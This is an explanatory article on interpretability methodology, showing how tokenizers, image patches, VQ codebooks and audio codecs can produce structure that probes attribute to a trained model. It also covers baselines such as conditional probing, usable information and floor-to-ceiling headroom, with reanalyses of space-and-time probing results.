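# Separating what a fixed input encoder contributes from what the trained model contributes in interpretability findings

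## Fixed input encoders and what interpretability methods measure

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it as well as its answers. Researchers have looked inside trained models for parts of speech, sentiment, the size of numbers and many other properties. For most of these models, a separate component called the front-end, or input encoder, first turns raw data into the vectors or symbols that the main model receives. It may cut text into tokens, an image into patches or codes, or a recording into codec symbols, and it stays fixed while the main model trains.

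If a fixed input encoder already sorts inputs by some property, an interpretability method may well detect that property in the model even if training taught the model nothing about it. How serious this problem is depends on what reaches the model, which differs a good deal between text, images and sound.

### From a sentence to hidden states

A tokenizer is a fixed rule that cuts text into units from a set vocabulary. It might turn the sentence "The museum bought 157 maps." into eight tokens: The, museum, bought, 1, 5, 7, maps and the full stop. Most language models use some form of byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes step by step. The procedure starts from single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until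 the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To cut new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

Tokenizers can split numbers arbitrarily. GPT-3's tokenizer had a token for some three-digit numbers but not for their neighbours, because of how often each string occurred. Designers of later tokenizers chose explicit rules for numbers. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama split every number into single digits, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into threes from the left. The tokenizer described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cuts from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, and the tokens line up with millions, thousands and units. The direction of the cuts can affect accuracy. Singh and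 Strouse found that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75.6% of additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers with the default cuts, and 97.8% when commas forced the cuts to run from the right.

A model cannot calculate with token names, so it looks up each token in an embedding table, a list with one vector per token. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model. The lookup ignores context, so "maps" gets the same vector in the museum sentence as in "she maps the coastline", where it is a verb.

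The looked-up vectors form layer 0. Each later layer revises them, and the vector that a network holds for one input position at one layer is a hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the existing vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the hidden states at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

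where $h_0$ is the input embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds by drawing on other positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what a small feed-forward network adds at each position separately. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) The input embedding stays in the sum at every depth. Later layers can add something that cancels it, but nothing in the architecture makes them do so. A measurement at layer 20 is thus in part a measurement of the input.

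### The same steps for images and sound

The simplest front-end for images is a grid. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, giving HW/P² patches. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches, each a list of 768 pixel values. A linear map, the patch embedding, turns each list into one input vector, and the model adds a position vector to mark the patch's place. The grid is fixed, but the patch embedding is trained with the rest of the model. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors start out with no information about which patches are next to each other, so if a trained model represents the layout of the image, it learned to do so in training.

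Models that generate pictures token by token usually use a VQ codebook instead, which is a finite list of vectors. Vector quantization (VQ) replaces each piece of an image or sound with the nearest entry in the list. In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020), a convolutional encoder turns the image into a small grid of vectors $\hat z_{ij}$, and the system replaces each vector with the codebook entry $z_k$ that minimizes the distance $\|\hat z_{ij} - z_k\|$. The encoder and codebook are trained together with a decoder that rebuilds the image. Afterwards, a transformer learns to predict the sequence of entry numbers, typically 256 of them (a 16 by 16 grid) from a codebook of 1,024.

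A code in an image generator's codebook does not work like a word. In *Grouped Speculative Decoding for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors in a recent generator's codebook were spread almost evenly, with no obvious clusters of meaning. They also found that the same code produced different colours and details depending on the codes around it.

Audio models use codecs, which are programs that compress sound and rebuild it. A neural codec has an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025, in the survey *Discrete Audio Tokens*). The music generator MusicGen (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023, *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*) is built on a codec called EnCodec. The encoder takes in 32,000 samples of sound a second and condenses every 640 into one frame, so half a minute of music becomes 1,500 frames, at 50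 a second. The codec describes each frame with four symbols, one from each of four codebooks of 2,048 entries. The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later one encodes the error that remains, so that the sum of the four chosen vectors approximates the frame. The music generator in *Shao* (2026) works on the same kind of layered code.

MusicGen's transformer then looks the symbols up in its own embedding tables. It receives each codebook entry's index, not its vector, so if two codebook vectors lie close together, the transformer has to learn from the data that the two symbols are alike. The codec does pass on its grouping of frames, since frames that share a symbol at one level of the code are identical input to the transformer at that level.

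### What is fixed, what is frozen and what trains with the model

These components differ in when they take shape and in how much of the surrounding input they can use.

| Component | How it comes about | Use of context |
|---|---|---|
| Token boundaries | Merge rules and digit rules, settled before training | Nearby characters only |
| Patch grid | The designer's choice of patch size | None |
| Embedding table | Trains with the main model | None |
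| Patch embedding | Trains with the main model in a standard vision transformer | None beyond the patch |
| VQ codebook with its encoder | Trains earlier to rebuild images or sound, then frozen | Surrounding image or sound |
| Vision encoder that feeds a language model | Trains earlier, often frozen | The whole image |

The last column matters most for interpretability. The lookup of "maps" cannot distinguish the noun from the verb, so if a hidden state does distinguish them, the layers above must be responsible. We can't make this inference for the last two rows. Esser and colleagues gave their image encoder an attention layer so that each code could draw on the whole picture. In speech, some tokenizers take their symbols from networks that other researchers had already trained to capture phonetic content. Researchers call these symbols "semantic tokens", although Mousavi and colleagues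 point out that they describe phonetic units more than meaning. A language model trained on these tokens gets much of its phonetic information from the tokenizer.

A vision transformer's output for each image patch already reflects the rest of the image, and developers can pass these outputs directly to a multimodal model, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. *LatentLens* (2026) reports early experiments with the vision encoder CLIP and the language model OLMo, in which 40% to 60% of the visual tokens were interpretable at layer 0, before the language model had processed them.

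### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states $h$ for many labelled inputs, fits a weight matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ predicts the label, and tests the probe on new inputs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the earliest work of this kind to 2015. That work trained classifiers on static word embeddings rather than on a deep network's layers. Static embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use the information a probe finds.

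For a yes-or-no property the usual score is accuracy, which means little until one knows what guessing would achieve. If 90% of the test items are "yes", a probe that always answers "yes" scores 90%. For a quantity the usual score is R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and on new data a bad probe can fall below 0. Belinkov asks of an imaginary result of 87.8 whether it is high or low. The number alone cannot settle that, and the literature he reviews compares it with majority guessing, with static word embeddings, with untrained networks and, at the top end, with a dedicated model or human performance.

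A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat h = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

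The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers, or another language model, then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a description, such as "numbers" or "words of praise".

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that a sparse autoencoder feature's description is a hypothesis about when the feature is active. The training objective does not take into account where a direction came from. The hidden state contains the input embedding, so a feature that is active on every occurrence of "museum" may only recover a row of the embedding table.

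### A probe for numbers above 99

An invented experiment shows how the front-end can mislead. A researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the size of numbers. They put every whole number from 0 to 199 into the museum sentence, sum the hidden states over each number's tokens, and train a probe to predict whether the number is above 99. The probe scores 100%, while guessing would score 50% because half of the numbers are above 99.

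Suppose the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Every number above 99 on the list then has three tokens, and every other number has one or two, so counting tokens answers the question without error. If the ten digit vectors share a component, the count is also easy to read from the summed vectors, even at layer 0, because three digits contribute more of that component than two. Reading only the last digit's hidden state would exclude the count at layer 0, but a single attention layer could add the number of preceding digits to that state.

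The same problem arises if the researcher uses a finer measurement and predicts the number itself. A rule that uses only the token count, and predicts the average of the listed numbers with that many digits, reaches an R-squared of 0.78.

Digit count is real information about size, so the probe's result is true. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) cites earlier work that improved arithmetic just by writing the digit count in front of each number. The mistake is to attribute this information to the model when the tokenizer supplied it. With a tokenizer like GPT-4's, all 200 numbers take one token each, so the shortcut disappears. It returns if the probe tests whether a number is above 999, because those numbers take more than one token. But a tokenizer like this also gives each of the 200 numbers its own vector in the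 embedding table, and training may have arranged some of these vectors by size. Dutulescu and colleagues doubt that training does so reliably, since many numbers occur too rarely in text.

Readers often cannot check which case applies. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) surveyed 120 recent papers on numeric reasoning and found that only about 10% report how the models they evaluate tokenize numbers.

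### Three possible sources of structure

Structure in a hidden state can come from the statistics of the data, from the front-end, or from computation that the main model learned. Three-digit numbers appear near different words than small numbers do ("page 157", but "3 children"), and any method that counts which words occur together, including a static word embedding, will pick up some of this. The token count comes from the front-end. A procedure that combines digits according to their place is an example of learned computation. In the number experiment, unusual inputs help to distinguish these sources. "0098" has four digit tokens but is below 99, and "a hundred and fifty-seven" contains no digits, so a probe that has learned to count digit tokens fails on both.

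The sources overlap. Byte pair encoding builds its vocabulary from frequencies in text, so the tokenizer already reflects data statistics, and a frozen vision encoder was itself trained. Most findings will have more than one source, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

Different controls remove different possible sources of a finding. A probe on the input alone sets a baseline for probes on the model's hidden states, and the room above that baseline is what learned computation could add. A random-weight control repeats the analysis on an untrained network of the same design, which removes everything learned in training but keeps the tokenizer and the test inputs. Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers changes the input encoder but keeps the text the same.

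That last comparison changes the output as well as the input, because a language model also has to produce tokens. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. When the model had to write the answer digit by digit, probes at the equals sign could read only the answer's first digit. When it had to write the answer as one token, they could read all three digits by the last layer. The tokenization of the question made little difference. A tokenizer can therefore affect hidden states through the tokens the model has to produce as well as through the input vectors, and a probe on the input alone would miss the effect of the output tokens.

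The best-known control in the probing literature gives the inputs random labels and checks how well the probe can learn them, which exposes a probe that succeeds by memorising. A probe that counts digit tokens would pass this test easily, because the token count is a real pattern and needs no memorising. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, therefore also requires a control based on the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

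## How to define what a model adds to its input

A probe on the input supplies a baseline for a probe on hidden states, but it is less obvious what the difference between their results measures. A model cannot add information to its input in the standard mathematical sense, so the difference does not measure added information in that sense.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty about a property $Y$ by its entropy $H(Y)$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the property and another variable $R$ is the uncertainty that knowing $R$ removes:

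$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as an attempt to estimate this quantity, with a hidden state in the place of $R$. They then applied a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. If a model computes its hidden states $h(X)$ from the input $X$ and from nothing else, then

$$I(Y;h(X)) \le I(Y;X)$$

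Computation can lose information about $Y$ but cannot create it, so any information about $Y$ that a probe finds in the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer language model, was already in the input sentence.

The two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, because one could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. The hidden states of such a network vary smoothly with its weights. For any two different texts, the weight settings that give both exactly the same final hidden state form a set of measure zero, and with probability one the weights are outside that set at random initialization and after any fixed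 number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same state.

The proof also covers untrained networks. A transformer with random weights keeps all the information in its input, so "the hidden states contain information about $Y$" is true of both trained and untrained networks. This holds even when $Y$ is a fact about the world. The name "Nairobi" picks out one city, which has one latitude, so in this sense the name carries full information about the latitude, even for a reader who doesn't know what it is.

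Pimentel and colleagues measured how far BERT's hidden states improved on static word embeddings in eleven languages. In English, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on static embeddings left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

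In Turkish the part-of-speech gain was −0.13 bits. In theory a negative gain is impossible, because BERT's hidden state identifies the word and so contains everything that a static embedding of that word does. The probe had failed to learn how to extract the property from the examples it had. So even these deliberately powerful probes partly measured how easy the property was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of ease of extraction, which they left to others.

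### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one in the same year. Their example is an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but it is useless to anyone who cannot do that computation. They therefore count only what a reader from a limited family $\mathcal V$ can extract, for instance the family of all linear classifiers:

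$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ assigns to the true answer given $R$. The first expression is the average log loss of the best reader in the family, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same loss for a reader given no input. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions of a quantity, with an error of fixed size, usable information equals R-squared times the variance of $Y$, so the R-squared of a linear probe is already a measure of usable information.

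The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Suppose the input is two random bits and the property is whether they differ. A linear reader of the two bits does no better than chance. If a network computes the answer and stores it as a single number, the same reader is right every time, so the computation has created one bit of usable information. But a reader with a small hidden layer can compute the answer from the input bits, so for that reader the network has added nothing.

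What a model adds therefore depends on the probe, and researchers disagree about which probe to choose. Pimentel and colleagues favour the strongest one available, because a probe's log loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. The second view is better suited to separating a model from its front-end, since a probe with unlimited capacity would find no difference between the two.

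The gap between present and extractable information can be large. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the result that each set of GPT-2 hidden states comes from only one text, and treats finding that text efficiently as the hard part. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text, which no linear probe could do, by running the model on candidate tokens, one position at a time, until a hidden state matches.

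*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from hidden states to whole datasets. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, which can be roughly estimated by the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. The paper uses Conway's Game of Life as an example, where a few rules for switching cells on and off produce moving objects. An observer with unlimited computation needs only the rules, but one with limited computation does better to learn the objects and how they behave.

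None of these definitions requires the computation to be learned. A wide layer of random units can make a property linearly readable even if it was not linearly readable in the input. Usable information beyond the input therefore shows that the network computed something, but showing that training produced the computation requires a comparison with an untrained network.

### Conditional probing

The common way to apply a baseline is to train one probe on the hidden state, another on the baseline, and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues showed that this can hide what a model adds. In their method, conditional probing, the second probe still sees only the baseline $B$, but the first sees the baseline and the hidden state together:

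$$\text{Perf}([B;h]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros fill the space of the missing hidden state. If performance is the negative of the log loss, the difference estimates the conditional usable information, which is what readers in the family can extract from the two together, less what they can extract from the baseline alone:

$$I_{\mathcal V}([B;h] \to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(B \to Y)$$

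A property made of two independent random bits shows why the methods differ. Suppose the embedding layer reveals only the first bit, so a probe on the baseline scores 1 bit out of 2.

| The hidden state holds | Probe on the hidden state | Subtraction | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Subtraction gives the same result for a hidden state that only copies the first bit and one that has computed the second. Conditional probing distinguishes them because it does not penalize the hidden state for dropping information that the baseline still has.

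Part of speech is a real example of this. Most words have one usual part of speech, which can be predicted from their embedding, but a few, like "maps", need context. A late layer could lose information about the word's identity and still encode the part of speech of ambiguous words. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this with linear classifiers in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings. Under subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings fades, while the information that depends on context persists into deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embeddings, the second layer scored lower than the first by 0.04 bits under subtraction and 0.02 bits under conditional probing. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the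 same pattern.

However, the embedding layer is a narrow baseline. In the number experiment, the embedding of a number's last digit does not encode how many digits come before it. Conditional probing on that embedding would therefore attribute to the model everything that can be predicted from the number of digit tokens.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that researchers declare the baseline as a set of simple inputs, chosen to fit the scientific question, and add an upper reference point. Let $X$ be the full input and $O$ the declared simple part or summary of it. The floor $F$ and the ceiling $C$ are

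$$F = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E[\text{Var}(Y \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the variance in $Y$ that remains once $O$ or $X$ is known. The floor is thus the best R-squared that any predictor can reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best from the full input. The gap $C - F$ is the headroom. A probe on the hidden state with the score $R_h^2$ recovers the share

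$$U = \frac{R_h^2 - F}{C - F}$$

In the number experiment, the token count alone gives an R-squared of 0.78, and the digits determine the number, so the ceiling is 1. A probe that scores 0.90 therefore recovers only a little over half of the headroom between those two values. If a model receives its input through a lossy codec, $X$ has to be the codec's symbols and not the original recording, because the model cannot recover what the codec discarded.

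Garg applied the measure to scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Sequencing machines count the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. These counts vary partly because cells differ biologically and partly because of technical noise, which increases as sequencing depth (the number of molecules read from a cell) falls. The probe's target was a gene's effective precision, which depends on both kinds of variation. The floor used sequencing depth alone, and the ceiling used depth together with the counts. Garg estimated the biological variation from one half of the cells and took all the inputs from the other half, so that the ceiling couldn't simply recompute its target.

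| Cells | Floor | Ceiling | Probe on scGPT | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, 10k dataset | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Blood, 20k dataset, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Breast tumour | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |
| Lung tumour | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |

The probe on scGPT's hidden states scores 0.81 in the first blood dataset and 0.57 in the second, but nearly all of this difference comes from the data. Depth alone scores 0.60 in the first and only 0.13 in the second. The probe recovers (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.97 − 0.60), or 57%, of the headroom above depth in the first dataset and (0.57 − 0.13)/(0.97 − 0.13), or 52%, in the second. In all four datasets, scGPT's hidden states contain some biological variation beyond what depth predicts, though well short of what the counts would allow.

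$U$ subtracts one separately measured score from another, so it can miss information that the model adds. A hidden state that holds only the second of the two bits in the earlier example would get a share of zero. Garg also defines a conditional version, in which the probe receives $O$ and $h$ together. With perfect predictors, the plain share cannot exceed the conditional one, so it may understate but will not overstate what the model adds.

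### A score that fell because the data changed

The clearest test of the framework uses simulated data for which Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly. Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to perform meta-analysis, which here meant estimating an overall effect from 32 studies of the same effect. For each study, the model received the reported effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. The true effects also varied between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model never received. The right weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so to weight the studies well, the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from the spread of the reported effects.

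The probe predicted the logarithm of the summed weights,

$$Y = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The floor used only the sampling variances, which contain no information about $\tau^2$. Garg then tested the models on noisier studies, in which sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance instead of 31%. For the largest model, the probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the prediction error rose twelvefold.

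| | Familiar studies | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% |

The ceiling fell by more than the probe score did, and the recovered share stayed about the same (the small rise is within the variation between training runs). The drop in raw scores is therefore not evidence that the model's representation broke down. A probe for $\tau^2$ itself gave the same result. Its raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while its share went from 84% to 85%. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have missed this, because its gain with linear probes dropped from 0.58 to 0.31, which looks like a loss in the model.

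A steady share does not mean that the model predicted well on the noisier studies. On familiar studies its error was within 3% of that of an ideal predictor that knows $\tau^2$, but on the noisier ones it was about twice as large. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the model has to estimate $\tau^2$, but Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$. The later steps that turn the hidden state into a prediction may have failed even though the information could still be read from that state.

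Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. Write $Z$ for the hidden quantity that the model has to infer, here $\tau^2$, and $E$ for the evidence about it, here the reported effects. The headroom then satisfies both

$$C - F \le \frac{\mathbb E[L(O)^2\, \text{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(Y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C - F \le \frac{M^2\, I(E;Z \mid O)}{2\, \text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $L(O)$ limits how steeply $Y$ changes with $Z$, $M$ is the most that $Y$ can vary as $Z$ varies, and the mutual information is in natural units instead of bits. The first bound covers weak target sensitivity. If $Y$ hardly depends on $Z$, the simple inputs already predict it and the floor rises to meet the ceiling. The second covers weak identification. If the evidence reveals little about $Z$, no reader of the full input can do much better than the simple inputs, and the ceiling falls to meet the floor.

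Both happened in the meta-analysis, but the falling ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the lost headroom. Garg used simulated gene counts to vary the two separately, and the headroom stayed large only when the target depended on the hidden quantity and the evidence was good. When headroom is close to zero, even a high probe score cannot show whether the model infers anything.

### How the declared baseline changes the answer

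The same probe can look strong or weak depending on the baseline. The number probe, with an R-squared of 0.90, recovers a little over half of the headroom when the baseline is the token count. If the baseline also includes the first digit, the floor rises to 0.87 and the share drops to about a fifth. If the baseline includes every digit and its place, the floor is 1 and no headroom remains. $O$ and $X$ then carry the same information, and by the data-processing inequality the model cannot add any.

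Each of these baselines is valid. The first tests whether the hidden state reveals more than the number's length, and the second tests whether it reveals more than the length and leading digit. Garg therefore advises researchers to choose the baseline before looking at probe scores, and to report a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single choice is natural.

Sometimes the choice of baseline makes little difference. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, on the gap between two electron energy levels in molecules, then probed for each level separately. The poorest baseline listed a molecule's atoms and charge, and the richest added its overall shape and several electrical and thermal properties. Moving from the poorest to the richest lowered the recovered share from 71% to 69% for the lower level and from 86% to 82% for the upper one. The choice mattered much more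 in Garg's re-analysis of four well-known language-model studies, where the share for one board-game probe fell from 72% to 45% as the baseline grew richer.

Errors in the floor and ceiling also affect $U$. Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate both by training predictors, and a weak predictor gives too low a value, which inflates $U$ in either case. For the first blood dataset, a floor of 0.50 instead of 0.60 would raise the share from 57% to 66%, and a ceiling of 0.90 instead of 0.97 would alone raise it to 70%. Garg's ceiling for real cells may well be somewhat low, because its predictors used 27 summary statistics for each gene instead of the raw counts. The scGPT probe used a compressed version of the hidden states, which lowers $U$.

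The meta-analysis shows how much a weak predictor can change the result. Using only linear regression, Garg estimated the ceiling at 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, which raised the recovered share from 78% to 95%. The linear version is still a fair comparison of what a linear reader gets from the hidden state and from the chosen summaries of the input, but it is no longer an upper limit. A network can make information linearly readable that wasn't before, which could push the share above 100%.

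If the ceiling cannot be estimated, setting it to 1 is the cautious choice, because this can only lower a positive share. This does not help when the floor is high, because the share is then very sensitive to small changes in the probe's score. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, a change of 0.01 in the score moves the share by 33 percentage points. In such cases, it is better to compare the probe's score with the floor directly, including the uncertainty in both.

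### Predicting the hidden state from known features

A share of headroom measures one property at a time and does not show which of two properties shapes the hidden state more. To compare properties, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from several groups of known features. They record the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, then remove one group of features and fit the regression again. The increase in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond all the others.

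They tried this on BERT and on versions of the speech model wav2vec2. In the basic speech model, removing either acoustic or phonetic features from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did. Ordinary probes might suggest that the speaker's identity matters more, since they identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two kinds of probe disagreed most in a version fine-tuned to recognize speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe still identified speech sounds with better than baseline accuracy, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance.

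This method can control for the input by including input features in the regression alongside the property of interest. Shen and colleagues used static word embeddings to represent what the words alone provide. These embeddings contributed more than syntactic features did in BERT and in both speech models they tested this way. Removing the syntactic features still raised the unexplained variance, however, so word identity cannot account for the whole syntactic contribution.

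The result depends on the feature list, just as $U$ depends on the declared baseline. Shen and colleagues warn that a larger or richer group of features can appear to contribute more, and that a linear regression may miss nonlinear relationships. Variance also doesn't measure importance to the model, since a property that takes up one direction out of 768 explains little of the variance but could still determine the output. Their syntactic features include a word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives directly as a position vector added to its input, so some of what looks like syntax in BERT may come from the input.

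## Probing the input alone: maps, board games, truth and emotions

Anyone with a published study's inputs and labels can set a floor for its probe scores without access to the model, by training the same kind of probe on the inputs alone. In 2026 several researchers compared such floors with the published scores behind well-known claims about language models, and found that some claims were much better supported than others.

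The baselines they used draw on different sources of information.

| Baseline | What it learns from | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of characters or words (n-grams) | Only the probe's own labelled examples | The spelling or wording gives the property away |
| Layer 0 | Training of the embedding table with the model | The tokens carry the property before any use of context |
| Static word embeddings | A large, separate body of text | Word associations are enough |
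| Static entity vectors | Wikipedia, with one vector per article | The associations of the right person or place are enough |

N-grams are runs of neighbouring characters or words. A probe on n-gram counts must learn everything about the language from the labelled examples. Static word embeddings such as GloVe already summarise billions of words of text, and can place "Nairobi" near "Kenya" before the probe is trained on any coordinates. A high score with GloVe therefore shows that word associations can predict the property, but not that a model's front-end supplied it, because no language model here receives GloVe vectors as input.

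Layer 0 is the input the model receives, so probing it comes closer to testing the encoding. But training can store word associations in the embedding table, so the probe may also pick up what the model learned.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, took the hidden state at each name's last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. The R-squared was 0.88 for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 0.91 for the largest (70 billion). Probes predicting the year of death of 37,539 historical figures scored 0.79 and 0.84 on the same two models. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than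 superficial statistics and had the basic ingredients of a world model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran both probes on the same names with the same training-test split. The static baseline for each name is the average of its words' vectors. The table gives R-squared on the test items that have a GloVe vector.

| What the probe receives | Latitude / longitude | Year of death |
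|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, last token | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, later layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, later layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
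| The true country or century and nothing else | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 |

More than half of Llama's R-squared is thus available without any processing of context. Averaging the input embeddings over all of a name's tokens still leaves a large gap, so the rest does not come only from combining the pieces of the name.

Static entity vectors close much of that gap. Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two places with the same name, but the Wikipedia2Vec project gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it links with. On the places and people that have such a vector, the entity vectors reached an R-squared of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Pythia scored 0.77 and 0.81 for the coordinates and 0.74 for the year, and Llama scored 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82. The comparison favours the entity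 vectors, since each one already identifies which place or person a name refers to, and their training text is also the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can score this well, not as a fair competitor to the language models. The entity vectors were also less precise than their R-squared suggests, with a median location error of 2,450 km, against about 1,190 km for Pythia and 760 km for Llama.

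Barenholtz also looked for words that could carry the signal. The GloVe vectors of place names further east tend to be closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west tend to be closer to the names of American universities. Together these words separate the Americas from much of the rest of the world, although none of them states a longitude.

### Countries or coordinates

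The last row of the table shows why this kind of sorting scores so well. A predictor that always gives the average coordinates of a place's country reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a probe can score highly without locating anything within a country. Llama's probe located places only weakly within countries, where its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at 0.35, compared with 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the true country, which removed all detail within countries, the R-squared for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better mostly because they assign places to the right country and people to the right century, which richer word associations could also make possible.

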